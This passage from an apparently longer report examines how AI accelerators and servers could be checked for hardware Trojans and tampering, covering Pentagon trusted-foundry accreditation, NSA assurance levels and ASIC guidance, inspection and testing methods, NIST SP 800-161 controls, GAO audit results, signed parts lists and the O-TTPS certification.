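All the winners will share the $500 million, which is not much in this industry. Intel's foundry business had an operating loss of $2.1 billion in the second quarter of 2026 alone. Only $293 million of its $5.8 billion in revenue that quarter came from outside customers, and the rest came from Intel itself. A few hundred million dollars of military orders would noticeably increase Intel's outside business, which probably helps explain why Intel pursues them. TSMC has less reason to pursue them because it already has more customers than it needs.

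### From 12 nanometers to 3

Chipmakers label their processes in nanometers. A smaller number generally means that more transistors fit in the same area and use less energy per calculation, although the number no longer measures any particular part of a transistor.

The most advanced accredited process appears to be GlobalFoundries' 12-nanometer process in Malta, which DMEA accredited in 2023, according to Electronics360's *GlobalFoundries becomes DoD trusted supplier* (2023). In a chart Chesebrough presented in October 2024, trusted suppliers' processes go down to 12 nanometers, and 10, 7 and 5 nanometers appear separately as the state of the art. GlobalFoundries' *From Fab to the Field*, which describes what the company offers defense customers from its accredited plants, lists nothing newer than the 12-nanometer generation.

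TSMC made NVIDIA's V100 accelerator, introduced in 2017, on a 12-nanometer process. NVIDIA moved to 7 nanometers in 2020, and TSMC makes the GPUs in NVIDIA's current Vera Rubin system on a 3-nanometer process. The V100 had about 21 billion transistors on a single die. Blackwell, the generation before Vera Rubin, has 208 billion on two dies, each about as large as the V100's but with roughly five times as many transistors.

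12-nanometer chips can train a large language model. OpenAI reported in 2020 that it had trained GPT-3 on V100s, which are 12-nanometer chips. But a developer who insisted on an accredited foundry today would need far more chips and electricity than its competitors for the same training run, and would first have to pay for the design of a new accelerator for that foundry's process. Few frontier developers would accept that disadvantage to get a cleared workforce.

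According to the National Academies, if the Pentagon had started building an AI supercomputer with its own chips around 2018, security rules would have limited it to a 90-nanometer process, the most advanced that the Trusted Foundry program then supported. NVIDIA was already selling the V100 at the time. Arranging to use a newer plant can also take a long time. In one billion-dollar Air Force project, engineers quickly finished designing a jam-resistant GPS system, but it took years to get through the rules and justify using facilities in the United States.

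The same study states that current policy prevents the department from using advanced chips made abroad by foreign companies. This is nearly true for custom chips but seems too strong for off-the-shelf accelerators, which the trusted-supplier rule doesn't cover.

TSMC makes more than 90 percent of the world's leading-edge logic chips, according to NIST, and it now makes some of them in the United States. In early production, the share of usable chips at its first Arizona plant was about 4 percentage points higher than at comparable plants in Taiwan, according to Fortune's *TSMC's Arizona chip production yields surpass Taiwan in win for U.S. push* (2024). The Arizona plant removes one objection to TSMC as a military supplier, but the company is still Taiwanese, which would complicate its clearance. There is no public sign that DMEA has accredited the plant.

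Intel would have an easier time getting accredited than TSMC because it is an American company with long experience of Pentagon programs. But GlobalFoundries and SkyWater, a smaller American chipmaker, both publicized their accreditations, and Intel would probably have done the same in July 2026 if it had won one for its 18A process. As of late 2026, then, probably no leading-edge line at TSMC or Intel is accredited. DMEA's list of accredited suppliers is authoritative and can change at any time.

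An accredited Intel plant would bring the program's chipmaking technology almost level with the industry's, but it wouldn't cover today's accelerators unless their designers moved production there. NVIDIA made test chips on 18A through RAMP-C and agreed in September 2025 to buy $5 billion of Intel's stock. The agreement covers custom processors and PC chips, but NVIDIA did not commit to having any of its own chips made by Intel.

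### Accredited packaging

An accelerator also needs a kind of packaging that few companies can provide. Its memory has to sit very close to the processor, so the packaging plant typically mounts both on an interposer, a thin piece of silicon that carries thousands of fine connections between them. Ordinary packaging can't make connections that dense.

At least one advanced packaging operation is accredited. DMEA accredited SkyWater's Florida site in Category 1A in May 2024, according to SkyWater (2024). But in a later description of its plans, SkyWater lists silicon interposers and methods for stacking chips directly on top of each other among the technologies it is still developing there. The accreditation therefore doesn't show that the site can package a modern accelerator, or that it can do so in the numbers AI developers buy.

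The government had planned to use $3 billion from the CHIPS and Science Act to build up the advanced packaging industry through the National Advanced Packaging Manufacturing Program. In 2026 the GAO reported that the Department of Commerce had canceled or paused the program's awards.

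## How the chip itself is checked

When no accredited supplier can make a chip the military needs, officials have to find evidence that they can trust a chip made elsewhere. They can look in the design files, test results and data from the manufacturer.

In 2022 a congressional committee, quoted in the U.S. Air Force's *MQA Report*, said the Pentagon had decided to work with leading commercial chip companies to measure the processes they already use to protect designs, develop those processes further and write them into standards. The Pentagon called this "quantifiable assurance." The approach is attractive because commercial plants already produce much of the data. For example, a foundry constantly measures its wafers to keep its yield up, and an unexplained change in the measurements might reveal tampering. A chipmaker that won't accept clearances and audits might still agree to share such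 data, but the Pentagon would then depend on the company to report it honestly.

The Pentagon's 2025 instruction on trusted microelectronics applies evidence-based assurance across the department. According to Executive Gov, officials can weigh test results, security features, a supplier's practices and its strategy for intellectual property. In chipmaking, "intellectual property" often means licensed circuit blocks. The instruction, DoD (2025), makes the undersecretary for research and engineering responsible for developing the assurance methods.

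Checking the chip itself hasn't replaced accreditation, partly because no test can show that a design stayed secret. Engineers must also repeat the checks for every new design, whereas one accreditation covers all the trusted work of a given kind at a site.

The NSA's *DoD Microelectronics* (2022), which sets out the Pentagon's levels of assurance, concedes in a footnote that the government has no specific means of assessing whether a person might commit sabotage. A security clearance is a substitute for such an assessment. The footnote calls redundancy an equally valid method, which could mean having a second person independently check the first person's work.

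### The Joint Federated Assurance Center

The NSA wrote its guidance with the Joint Federated Assurance Center (JFAC), a group of Pentagon organizations that helps military programs find and fix weaknesses in software and hardware. JFAC's hardware laboratories belong to the NSA, the Air Force Research Laboratory, the Navy's surface warfare center at Crane, and the Army's development command, according to the NSA's *DoD Microelectronics* (2024), a guide to programmable chips.

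A program office can ask these laboratories for advice or a threat assessment tailored to its system. The NSA's *DoD Microelectronics Guidance* directs programs to a website that requires a Common Access Card, the Defense Department's identity card. An AI developer without a military program has no obvious way to ask for the same help.

### How a program picks a level

A level of assurance (LoA) is a grade for how much protection a chip needs. There are three levels, and a program office first decides which one applies to the whole system, such as an aircraft.

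LoA1 is for systems whose failure would meaningfully reduce a government capability but leave essential military operations available. LoA2 is for systems whose failure would have grave consequences and might harm essential operations, but the military could bring backups online and the failure wouldn't spread across many other systems. LoA3 is for systems whose failure would interrupt essential operations, might spread to many other systems at once, and might threaten the government's existence. The Milestone Decision Authority, the official who approves the program's progress from one stage to the next, makes the final choice of level.

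Analysts then consider each chip or subsystem. In the NSA's example, an aircraft program at LoA3 first assigns that level to every critical component, then works out what would happen if each one failed. A component stays at LoA3 if its failure would end the mission or degrade it unacceptably. It drops to LoA2 if the degradation would be acceptable, and to LoA1 if the effect would be negligible.

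To lower a component's level, the program must show both that the component's job is unimportant and that an attacker couldn't use it to reach something more critical. For example, a simple part that distributes power might handle no sensitive data, but an attacker who controlled it could disable an aircraft. For the same reason, a networked component can't have a lower level than any component it shares a trusted relationship or an unfiltered connection with.

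That rule would be expensive to follow in an AI training cluster, where thousands of accelerators exchange data continuously. Unless the operator filtered the connections, the network cards and management controllers would have to meet the same level as the most critical processor.

The criteria leave open which level a training cluster would need. They include harm to American people, property or interests, so an altered frontier model might well meet them. But they focus on military operations, and the official who decides has no role in a private data center.

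### How capable an attacker each level assumes

The level also determines which attacks a program must defend against. The NSA and its partners rate each attack by the access, technology and investment it would require. They also rate how useful it would be to the attacker, based on the value of its effect and how well the attacker could target and time it.

| | LoA1 | LoA2 adds | LoA3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
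| Access | One available point, such as an uncleared American, a foreign-owned supplier or an internet-connected network | One difficult point, such as a cleared American or an isolated network, or several available points | Several difficult points, such as people in different parts of the fabrication process |
| Technology | Public tools and straightforward advances on them | Tools that don't exist publicly but carry little risk of failure | Anything that research suggests a known adversary could develop |
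| Investment | Up to about 6 person-years of expert work | Up to 50 person-years across many specialties | A coordinated national program |
| Effect | Disables or takes over the system | Creates a weakness for later use | Degrades performance |
| Control | The attacker can aim and time the attack | The attack reaches only some systems, which the attacker can't choose | The attacker has little control over the target or result |

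An attack belongs at LoA1 only if it stays within all five limits. Suppose an engineer without a clearance at an American design house inserts a Trojan that took four person-years to develop and that the attacker can trigger at will. A program at LoA1 must defend against this attack. If the engineer had a clearance, or the Trojan had taken ten person-years, only programs at LoA2 and LoA3 would have to.

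The highest level, LoA3, adds the attacks that are least useful to an adversary. The reasoning is that an adversary is less likely to attempt an expensive attack with an unpredictable effect, so only the most critical systems need to consider it. A program at LoA3 usually needs its own threat analysis to decide which of these unlikely attacks matter.

Even at LoA1, a program for an AI accelerator would have to consider some attacks by staff at Taiwan's TSMC, because a foreign-owned company anywhere in the supply chain counts as an available point of access. But LoA1 excludes any attack that takes more than six person-years, which isn't much for an intelligence service that wants a frontier model. A developer worried about a capable government would need at least LoA2, and probably LoA3.

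The NSA says a component "can be considered to have achieved" a level while the program keeps the corresponding mitigations in place. The program office chooses and applies those mitigations, and can ask a laboratory for help. The process doesn't produce a certificate, and the NSA forbids using the guidance for advertising or product endorsement. Even a chip company that followed every recommendation would have no NSA finding to show customers that its chip was clean.

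### The 2026 guidance on custom chips

For four years after the NSA defined the levels, its detailed guides covered only field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs). On August 25, 2026, it published two reports on application-specific integrated circuits (ASICs), chips designed for one purpose or customer. One is the catalog of threats in 18 categories, and the other recommends ways to deal with them at LoA1. *NSA Issues New Guidance to Address ASIC Security Threats* (Jamison, 2026) explains that the level reports will rate the catalog's threats by the same factors of cost and usefulness.

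Both reports concern deliberate attacks, and the LoA1 report covers a chip from first specification to delivery. An attacker can alter the design requirements before anyone has drawn a circuit, and honest engineers may then build a weakness into the chip because the specification calls for it.

During design, an attacker's targets could include the company's computer networks, the licensed circuit blocks, the code that describes the circuit, the design software, and the scripts that run it. The design software converts the engineers' code into a netlist, a list of logic gates and the connections between them, and a compromised program could add gates that appear nowhere in the code. An attacker could also falsify the information designers depend on from the foundry about what its process can make.

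The next stages are physical design, in which engineers arrange the gates into a layout, and tapeout, when they send the finished layout to the foundry. After that, according to Rambus, the report covers wafer manufacturing, testing, personalization, dicing, packaging and delivery. Personalization gives each chip its own data, such as an encryption key, so an attacker at this stage could copy the keys without changing the circuit. The report also covers user documentation, presumably because a false instruction could lead a customer to leave a protection off.

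Many of the recommended mitigations control who can change the design. A company can keep its design work in a protected computing environment, give engineers access only to the files their job requires, and store approved versions in a controlled repository. It can also set acceptance criteria that a file must meet before it moves to the next stage. Other mitigations check the work. PQShield's *NSA releases best practices for security in ASIC development* reports that designers must treat licensed cryptographic blocks as untrusted and verify them independently. It also describes reconciling the layout after tapeout to confirm that the designers' protections are still there. This could catch a change made between the designer's approval and the printing of the chip.

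A program may have to achieve a level of assurance, but it has some choice about how. Intelligence Community News reports that the LoA1 guidance offers several options so that users can choose what suits them, and Rambus describes program offices as responsible for assessing their own threats. PQShield, which works on cryptography and licenses hardware designs, presents these measures as mandates, which seems too strong.

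The guidance starts from the Pentagon's existing duty to use accredited suppliers for custom military chips. It recommends additional validation when trusted services aren't available or when a program decides it needs more confidence. It also recommends additional validation for any development or manufacturing work done outside the trusted process. This recommendation would apply to most advanced chips, since few accredited companies can design, make and package them. If an accredited foundry made a chip from an unaccredited company's design, for example, the program should still examine the design.

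Much of an AI server lies outside the guidance, which deals mainly with single-die packages. Multi-chip modules and 3D packaging are outside its primary scope, though parts of it may still apply to them. NVIDIA's Blackwell accelerator, for example, has two processor dies and several stacks of memory in one package. The guidance also excludes firmware and other software that runs on the chip. It generally treats confidentiality as a separate concern, except where it overlaps with threats to the chip's integrity. A Trojan that leaked a model's weights would seem to fall within that overlap.

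Rambus argues that checking each die separately isn't enough when several share a package, because the dies exchange data and one may have access to another's memory. For example, a genuine network die could let an altered die read the model's weights if its designers assumed everything in the package was trustworthy.

The August report is the first of three on ASICs, so the guides for LoA2 and LoA3 are still to come. They may not take long, since the NSA published its FPGA guides for all three levels between December 2022 and June 2023. Guides for commercial off-the-shelf chips, which include most accelerators, may take longer. In 2022 the NSA anticipated guides for those chips at all three levels, but none are on its list of publications.

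### Reviewing the design

The earliest check happens before the chip is made. Reviewers read the code that describes the circuit and look for logic with no stated purpose, such as a counter that never affects the normal output, or a connection from a register holding secrets to a test port. In its FPGA series, the NSA published a method for engineers to review licensed blocks for Trojans, according to IC News' *NSA releases reports on protecting microelectronics from adversaries*. The agency later issued separate versions for LoA2 and LoA3.

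A reviewer can only check what the vendor supplies. Oberg (2024), in *How greater transparency from IP Vendors can enhance national security*, complains that vendors often deliver blocks without any evidence of their security. Some vendors also encrypt their code so that customers can use a block but can't read it. Those customers can test how the block behaves but have to trust the vendor about what is inside.

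Even when reviewers have the full code, a skilled attacker can make a Trojan look like an ordinary feature or an honest mistake. Modern chips contain many debugging circuits that engineers need and that can read memory and override normal controls. Whether such a circuit is a backdoor may depend on one condition in the code that unlocks it.

Formal verification can settle some of these doubts with a mathematical proof. An engineer specifies a property the circuit must have, for example that a stored key never reaches the debugging port while the port is locked. Software then tries to prove that the property holds for every possible sequence of inputs. If the software finds an exception, it reports the inputs that cause it. A successful proof therefore rules out violations of that property even when they depend on a rare trigger.

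However, the proof covers only the properties that engineers specified. A proof that the key never reaches the debugging port doesn't rule out a leak through the network connection. Large designs can also be too complex for the software to handle, so engineers often check one block at a time and make assumptions about the neighboring blocks. A wrong assumption can invalidate the proof for the whole chip.

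Engineers also use a formal method called equivalence checking to test whether the netlist does exactly what the design code describes. This would expose gates that a compromised design program had added. It can't expose a Trojan in the original code, since both the code and the netlist would contain it.

Design review takes a lot of skilled labor, though AI may reduce the amount needed. Participants in the January 2026 workshop on secure hardware at NIST listed AI-assisted analysis, formal methods and fuzzing (feeding a system large numbers of unusual inputs) among their priorities for checking hardware on a larger scale. But no design review can show that the foundry made the chip the reviewers approved.

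### Testing a finished chip

Electrical testing examines the finished chip without damaging it. In a logic test, a machine feeds in signals and checks that the outputs are correct. Manufacturers do this to every chip they sell because it finds most manufacturing defects. It is much worse at finding Trojans because, unlike defects, they are designed to avoid detection.

A Trojan might activate only when a 64-bit register holds one particular value. The register has 2^64 possible values, or about 18 billion billion, so a machine that tried a billion random values every second would need about 585 years, on average, to find the right one. An attacker could make the search even longer by requiring two such values in a row.

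Power analysis can detect a Trojan without finding its trigger. Engineers measure how much power a chip uses during a wide range of operations and look for differences from a reference chip, because extra circuits draw some power even when they're idle. But genuine chips also differ from one another because of variations in manufacturing. A Trojan of 1,000 transistors would account for about one in every 100 million transistors on a Blackwell die, which has about 104 billion. Engineers can improve the odds of detection by exercising one small region of the chip at a time, but normal variation could still hide a small Trojan.

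The comparison also requires a reference chip known to be clean, which engineers call a golden chip. Dark Reading's *4 integrated circuit security threats and how to protect against them* suggests getting reference chips from several factories, or at least from one separate trusted factory. This could expose a Trojan added at one factory, but not one in the design, because every factory would copy it.

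Getting references this way would be difficult for a leading accelerator. Another foundry couldn't manufacture chips directly from a layout drawn for TSMC's 3-nanometer process. Engineers would have to adapt the design to the second foundry's process, at great expense, and the resulting chips would still use different amounts of power than TSMC's.

### Taking a chip apart

A laboratory does not need a golden chip if it compares the silicon with the layout that the designer sent to the foundry. Technicians remove the package and strip the die one layer at a time, photographing each layer with an electron microscope. Software joins the photographs into a single image, lines it up with the layout and marks every place where the two differ. Analysts then decide whether each difference is a real change, dirt or damage from the stripping.

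Photographing the chip's circuitry is the most direct way to find a Trojan added at the mask shop or foundry. It works however rare the Trojan's trigger is, because the extra transistors and wires can be photographed whether or not they are active. An ordinary image could miss a change to the doping, the chemical impurities that determine how a transistor behaves, because doping can be altered without changing the transistor's shape.

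The laboratory also has to distinguish harmful changes from those the manufacturer makes for good reasons. After tapeout, the manufacturer adjusts the shapes in the layout so they print correctly, and may add metal with no electrical function to keep the wafer flat. Without a record of these adjustments, analysts could waste time on harmless differences or dismiss a harmful one as an adjustment.

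To measure how well the method works, researchers need chips with known differences, so they can count the changes it misses and the false alarms it raises. Puschner and colleagues (2023) ran such a test by comparing images of chips made on 90- to 28-nanometer processes against altered layouts. But even their newest chips were made on a much older process than today's accelerators, so the detection rates wouldn't necessarily hold for a 3-nanometer chip, whose features are far smaller and more crowded.

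False alarms matter more as chips grow. If the software wrongly flagged one transistor in a million, a Blackwell die would produce about 104,000 false alarms, and the analysts would have to resolve them all to be sure none was a Trojan.

Photographing a large die would also be slow. If each pixel covered a square 5 nanometers wide, one layer of an 800-square-millimeter die, about the size of the largest accelerator dies, would take 32 trillion pixels. A microscope that recorded 10 million pixels a second would need 37 days for that layer, and an advanced chip has more than a dozen. A laboratory could use several microscopes or start with the layer that contains the transistors, so a full inspection may be possible for an important chip, but it would be far too slow for routine use.

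The laboratory's examination destroys the chip, so the developer has to install a different one and rely on the sample's result. That is reasonable for a Trojan in the masks, which would appear in every chip printed from them, but much less so for a die swapped at the packaging plant, which might affect only one customer's order. Dark Reading recommends taking apart a small group of devices from each manufacturing facility, which would at least avoid treating a clean result from one facility as evidence about another.

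Chipmakers and buyers also lack a common measure for comparing these methods. An earlier NIST workshop report emphasizes metrics based on reference data sets for testing and certifying chips. If laboratories tested their methods on the same set of clean and altered designs, they could report comparable miss rates, and buyers would have some idea of how much to trust a clean result.

### Who would have to cooperate

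An outsider could not carry out all these checks on a commercial accelerator with only the chip. A laboratory could buy one, test it, take it apart and photograph its circuitry, but without the layout it would have nothing to compare the images with. Working out the circuit from the images alone would be an enormous job for a chip with billions of transistors, and the laboratory would still have to guess which functions the designer intended.

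The chip's designer would have to hand over the layout, and ideally the code and netlist as well. These files are among the company's most valuable secrets. The owners of any licensed blocks would also have to agree to let reviewers see their code, and judging by Oberg's complaint, many of them aren't used to providing even a summary of their security work.

The foundry would have to explain the changes it made after tapeout and give the laboratory enough information about its process to interpret the images. If the government wanted the manufacturing data that quantifiable assurance relies on, the foundry would have to share that too. The memory makers would face the same requests, because their dies sit in the same package and have layouts that the accelerator's designer may never have seen. The packaging plant would have to supply records linking the dies the laboratory examined to those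 in the finished product.

The Pentagon has little power to demand any of this because its orders are small. The largest AI developers buy accelerators by the hundreds of thousands, so they have more leverage and could make access to the files a condition of a large order. Participants in the 2026 NIST workshop also favored purchasing requirements as an incentive for suppliers. But buyers compete for scarce chips, and a developer that insisted on an inspection might receive its chips later than its rivals.

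Everyone involved has to accept the laboratory. A JFAC laboratory could probably keep NVIDIA's files secret, and an American developer might accept its findings. But a foreign government that suspected an American backdoor would have little reason to believe a laboratory partly run by the NSA, which has itself intercepted and altered hardware. That government would want its own experts to see the layout, and NVIDIA and the US government would both have strong reasons to refuse.

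Someone also has to check the layout, because a chip that matches its layout will still contain a Trojan if the layout does. The laboratory could rely on the match only if reviewers had examined the original code, and if equivalence checks had shown that the netlist matched that code and the layout matched the netlist. The designer would therefore have to give reviewers access during development, or keep every version of the design for them to examine later.

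## What NIST's supply-chain guidance asks for and who checks it

Civilian agencies can't normally send the computers they buy to the Pentagon's laboratories, and they mostly buy commercial products whose design files they never see. For advice on the risks, they turn to NIST. Its main guidance, *Cybersecurity Supply Chain Risk Management Practices for Systems and Organizations* (Special Publication (SP) 800-161 Revision 1; Boyens, Smith and colleagues, 2022), explains how an organization can find and reduce the risk that its suppliers, or their suppliers, will deliver malicious, counterfeit or badly made technology.

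NIST issued the first version of its supply-chain guidance in 2015 and Revision 1 in May 2022. In November 2024 it corrected errors and clarified some advice, mainly on software, according to a NIST notice. In December 2025 it posted a fillable version of the guidance's questionnaire for assessing suppliers.

By law, NIST writes security guidelines for federal information systems. These guidelines don't apply to national security systems, such as those that control weapons, unless the officials in charge of those systems agree. Private organizations can use SP 800-161 voluntarily. If an AI developer adopted it, no official would check whether the developer followed it.

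The White House budget office has required civilian agencies to manage supply-chain risks since 2016, but they have a lot of freedom in how they do it. SP 800-161 tells each organization to adapt the guidance to its size, resources and risks, and doesn't set out fixed steps. Two agencies could both follow it and check the same model of server in very different ways.

### One purchase of servers

Suppose a civilian weather agency wants to buy 200 servers with AI accelerators. NIST's guidance (Boyens et al.) divides the work of managing supply-chain risk among three levels of the agency.

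At the enterprise level, senior leaders write an agency-wide strategy and policy, choose who is in charge, and decide how much risk they will generally accept. For example, they might decide that the agency will buy critical equipment only from the maker or its authorized dealers. They probably won't discuss these 200 servers. An assessor visiting them would see a signed policy and perhaps the minutes of a risk committee.

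The forecasting office works at the mission level and adapts the policy to its own job. It might decide that storm warnings can't depend on a single supplier, or that it could tolerate a week's delay in delivery but not an undetected error in the forecasts. The assessor would see a second, more specific set of documents at this level.

At the system level, the people who buy and run the servers write a plan that describes the system, its suppliers and the safeguards they have chosen. The contracting officer puts the requirements into the contract, and technicians examine the servers when they arrive. Boyens and colleagues want staff to keep using and updating the plan, and warn against writing one just for compliance.

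The lower levels also have to pass information back up. If the technicians found a counterfeit memory module, the forecasting office would want to know whether its other systems had parts from the same dealer, which the technicians couldn't find out by themselves. The agency's leaders might stop buying from that dealer altogether.

Staff also have to decide which parts need the most attention, a step NIST calls criticality analysis. In an AI server, the accelerators, network cards and management controllers should rank high, and the fans low. NIST recommends several of its hardware checks for critical components "at a minimum," so staff can skip those checks for other parts. If analysts ranked the management controller low because it is cheap, it might never be inspected.

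The agency will also know much more about its server vendor than about companies further up the chain. NIST asks for an inventory that covers, at minimum, the agency's direct suppliers. The weather agency's inventory could therefore name one server maker and leave out NVIDIA, TSMC and SK Hynix. Boyens and colleagues do recommend researching suppliers further up the chain before signing a contract.

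### The controls that apply to hardware

NIST calls each safeguard a control, and SP 800-161 adapts NIST's general catalog of controls to supply chains. Four controls bear most directly on whether someone has tampered with a server.

Under the provenance control, the agency should document the origin and history of its systems, their components and their data. An assessor would see records such as purchase orders, serial numbers and shipping documents. Most of the advice Boyens and colleagues give on this control concerns software. They recommend a software bill of materials, which lists the components in a program, and they specify its format, its minimum contents and how to sign it. They give no comparable instructions for listing the parts of a server.

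An agency that adopts an optional addition to the provenance control must confirm that what it received is genuine and unaltered. *SR-4 Provenance*, a copy of NIST's catalog text, lists several ways to do this for hardware, including optical tags, digital signatures, anti-tamper labels, measurements of side effects such as power use, and physically unclonable functions, which identify a chip by tiny differences that arise in manufacturing. The catalog leaves a blank for the agency to fill in with its chosen methods. The agency could choose a sticker or a demanding laboratory measurement, so an assessor's finding that it meets this control means little unless you know which methods it chose.

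For tamper resistance and detection, the catalog requires the agency to have a tamper protection program. *Supply Chain Risk Management*, another copy of the catalog text, also lists evidence for an assessor to examine, beginning with the agency's policy, procedures and risk management plan. The assessor could learn from these documents, without inspecting a server, that a program exists.

The inspection control comes closest to examining the hardware itself. Staff should check critical systems for signs of tampering before using them and periodically afterward, and an assessor would see a log or report of their findings. NIST's supply-chain guidance on this control doesn't prescribe a method, so a technician could check the seals, open the lid and look for anything odd, or a laboratory could X-ray the circuit boards. A visual check might reveal a crude implant, but it would miss a malicious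 chip that looked like the part it replaced.

The last of the four, component authenticity, deals with counterfeits. The agency should have an anti-counterfeit policy, train its staff, report the counterfeits it finds, and buy from authorized suppliers where it can. It can also keep a list of approved bidders or manufacturers. An assessor would mostly see the policy, training records and the list, plus scan results if the agency scans its critical components for counterfeits. The control helps against someone like the Cisco counterfeiter, but it isn't meant to catch an implant added to a genuine server.

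SP 800-161 includes a baseline, a set of controls that agencies start from before adapting it to their needs. It also marks the controls that a main contractor should pass on to the relevant subcontractors. Several of the hardware controls have neither status:

| Control | In the baseline? | Passed on to subcontractors? |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance | No | No |
| Supplier assessments | No | No |
| Tamper resistance and detection | No | No |
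| Inspection | Yes | Yes |
| Component authenticity | Yes | No |
| Anti-counterfeit scanning | No | No |
| Criticality analysis | No | Yes |

If the weather agency adopted only the baseline, it would inspect its critical servers for tampering but wouldn't have to record where their parts came from. The baseline also omits criticality analysis, even though staff need it to know what to inspect. Agencies can add any of these controls, and those with sensitive systems should do so.

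### How the guidance becomes binding

NIST does not inspect the agencies or products covered by SP 800-161 or issue certificates of compliance. A certificate would be hard to design because each organization chooses its own controls and fills in many of the details. A server maker that advertised compliance with SP 800-161 would be reporting its own judgment or that of an assessor it had hired.

Agencies apply the controls partly through system authorization. Before a federal system goes into operation, staff rate how much harm a breach could do, select controls and put them in place. An assessor examines the controls, and a senior agency official decides whether to accept the system's risks and let it run. Monitoring continues after that.

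The official at the weather agency could refuse to authorize the new servers because their records were poor, or accept the gap in the records if the forecasts were urgent. An authorization therefore shows that someone considered the remaining risk tolerable, not that the hardware is uncompromised. The official also works for the agency that wants the servers. The authorization covers one system within a defined boundary, so another agency buying the same model would have to make its own decision.

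Agencies apply the controls to companies through contracts. An agency can, for example, require its main contractor to allow inspections or report a compromise, and to put the same terms into its subcontracts. This works best when a contractor is building something specially for the agency. Companies design commercial products for a worldwide market, and Boyens and colleagues warn that asking for more testing or documentation can raise the price. They suggest that agencies accept evidence a supplier already has where possible, such as a certificate for ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security.

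Some suppliers won't provide the information at any price an agency is likely to offer. MeriTalk, a trade publication, reported in 2026 that officials had told GAO during a review that they had limited visibility into product supply chains, partly because some manufacturers refused to share proprietary information about their sources. An order for 200 servers wouldn't give the weather agency much bargaining power.

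A large AI developer could write the same terms into its own contracts and would have a better chance of getting them accepted. If the developer also sold a cloud service to agencies, the agencies would first apply the security guidelines of FedRAMP, the government's program for cloud services, and then use SP 800-161 for anything FedRAMP didn't address. But approval of the cloud service wouldn't automatically extend to a separate data center where the developer had trained its model.

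### What auditors found in the agencies

In 2020 GAO reviewed how well 23 civilian agencies were managing these risks. It selected seven basic practices from NIST's guidance and compared them with each agency's documents. GAO's *Information Technology* (2020) gives these counts:

| Practice | Fully in place | Partly | Not in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive oversight | 3 | 2 | 18 |
| Agency-wide strategy | 1 | 4 | 18 |
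| Way to identify and document supply chains | 3 | 1 | 19 |
| Agency-wide risk assessments | 0 | 0 | 23 |
| Review of suppliers before purchase | 6 | 0 | 17 |
| Security requirements for suppliers | 0 | 2 | 21 |
| Procedures to detect counterfeit or compromised products | 3 | 0 | 20 |

Together, the agencies had fully implemented 16 of a possible 161 practices, or about 10 percent, and 14 agencies had implemented none. Only three had complete procedures for detecting counterfeit or compromised products before using them. None had a process for assessing supply-chain risks across the agency, so an office that discovered a bad supplier had no regular way to add that finding to a wider assessment.

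Even the few good marks are weak evidence about the hardware, because GAO mostly examined policies and procedures. An agency got full marks for counterfeit detection if it had developed suitable procedures, and GAO didn't take servers apart to see whether the procedures worked. It also withheld the agencies' names from the public version, so outsiders can't tell which ones did better.

The agencies most often said that they lacked federal guidance. Several were waiting for it from the Federal Acquisition Security Council, an interagency group that can also recommend excluding suppliers. GAO was not persuaded, because NIST's guidance had been available since 2015. GAO made 145 recommendations, one for each practice an agency had not fully implemented, and 17 of the 23 agencies agreed with all the recommendations they received.

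Six agencies sent GAO updates in May 2021, but GAO said none had fully carried out the recommendations. The agencies have probably improved in the more than five years since. The Pentagon did better on the same seven practices. GAO's *Information and Communications Technology* (2023) found four fully in place and three partly in place. Those three included reviewing suppliers and detecting counterfeits, so the Pentagon still had work to do on its ordinary computers, even though it accredits trusted chip suppliers.

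Most civilian agencies still hadn't adopted the basics of SP 800-161 after it had been available for five years and backed by a budget office requirement for four. That slow start matters for AI hardware because the guidance leaves most of the checking to the organization that buys the equipment. An AI developer might well be more diligent than the agencies were, but outsiders would want evidence of that.

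### Checking a server against a signed parts list

A buyer can get stronger evidence if the maker of a server supplies a signed record of the server's parts. This is one use of the digital signatures that NIST lists under provenance, and unlike most of the controls, it gives an assessor a test result.

At the factory, the maker records the model and serial number of each part. For each piece of firmware, it also calculates a hash, a short string that changes if anyone alters the firmware. The record identifies a security chip on the main board, which holds a secret key that never leaves the chip. The maker then signs the whole record with its own secret key.

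When the server arrives, the buyer's technicians use the maker's public key to verify the signature, which shows that nobody has changed the record. They send the security chip a random number, and the chip signs it with its secret key, proving that this is the machine the record describes. Finally, software reads the parts' identities and the firmware hashes, and the technicians look for anything that doesn't match the record.

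This check would reveal a swapped network card, old memory sold as new, or firmware changed in transit, if the record covered those parts and they reported their identities correctly. It would also have exposed the replica servers in the smuggling case, because moving a serial-number sticker with a hair dryer doesn't move the key inside a security chip.

The inventory check could still miss an implant. Some components have no identifier that software can read, and an attacker could design a malicious part to report the serial number of the one it replaced. The inventory software also runs on the machine it is examining, so malicious firmware might feed it false data. A genuine accelerator with a Trojan in its circuits would also match the record.

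Most of all, the buyer relies on the maker's honesty. If the maker's own staff installed an implant, they could leave it out of the record or list it as an ordinary part, and the signature would still be valid. A thief with the maker's signing key could also sign a false record. The check therefore can't reassure a foreign government that mainly suspects the maker. It protects buyers who trust the maker and worry about what happened to the server after it left the maker's hands.

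Repairs complicate the check in a large data center because a server stops matching its original record whenever a technician replaces a memory module or a network card. Someone has to sign an updated record, and the buyer also has to trust that person. If repairs happened every day and the records fell behind, staff would get used to mismatches and might ignore one caused by an attacker.

### An industry standard with a certificate

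Unlike SP 800-161, the Open Trusted Technology Provider Standard (O-TTPS) offers a certificate from outside the company. The Open Group, an industry standards body, published it in 2013 after discussions with technology companies, the Department of Defense and NASA. It covers commercial off-the-shelf products and addresses counterfeits and "maliciously tainted" products, meaning genuine ones that someone has tampered with. It became an international standard, ISO/IEC 20243, in 2015.

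O-TTPS sets requirements for every stage of a product's life, from design and sourcing through manufacture and distribution to disposal. To be certified, a company must satisfy an independent assessor recognized by The Open Group, which then lists the company in a public register. The certification program opened in February 2014, and IBM was the first company to qualify.

O-TTPS suits AI hardware better in some ways than the Pentagon's accreditation of trusted suppliers. Accelerators are commercial products, and a company can qualify without security clearances. A foreign government might also accept an international standard more readily than an NSA finding. In the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2016, Congress told the Secretary of Defense to assess O-TTPS or similar public standards.

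But O-TTPS certification, like the Pentagon's accreditation, covers a company's practices, so the buyer would still have to infer that a particular server was clean. In some other programs, a laboratory tests the product itself.

It is unclear whether The Open Group still accepts new applicants. Before relying on a supplier's claim to be certified, a buyer should look for a current entry in the register and check which part of the company that entry covers. A certificate from the program's early years would be weak evidence about an accelerator designed a decade later.

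### What specialists say is missing

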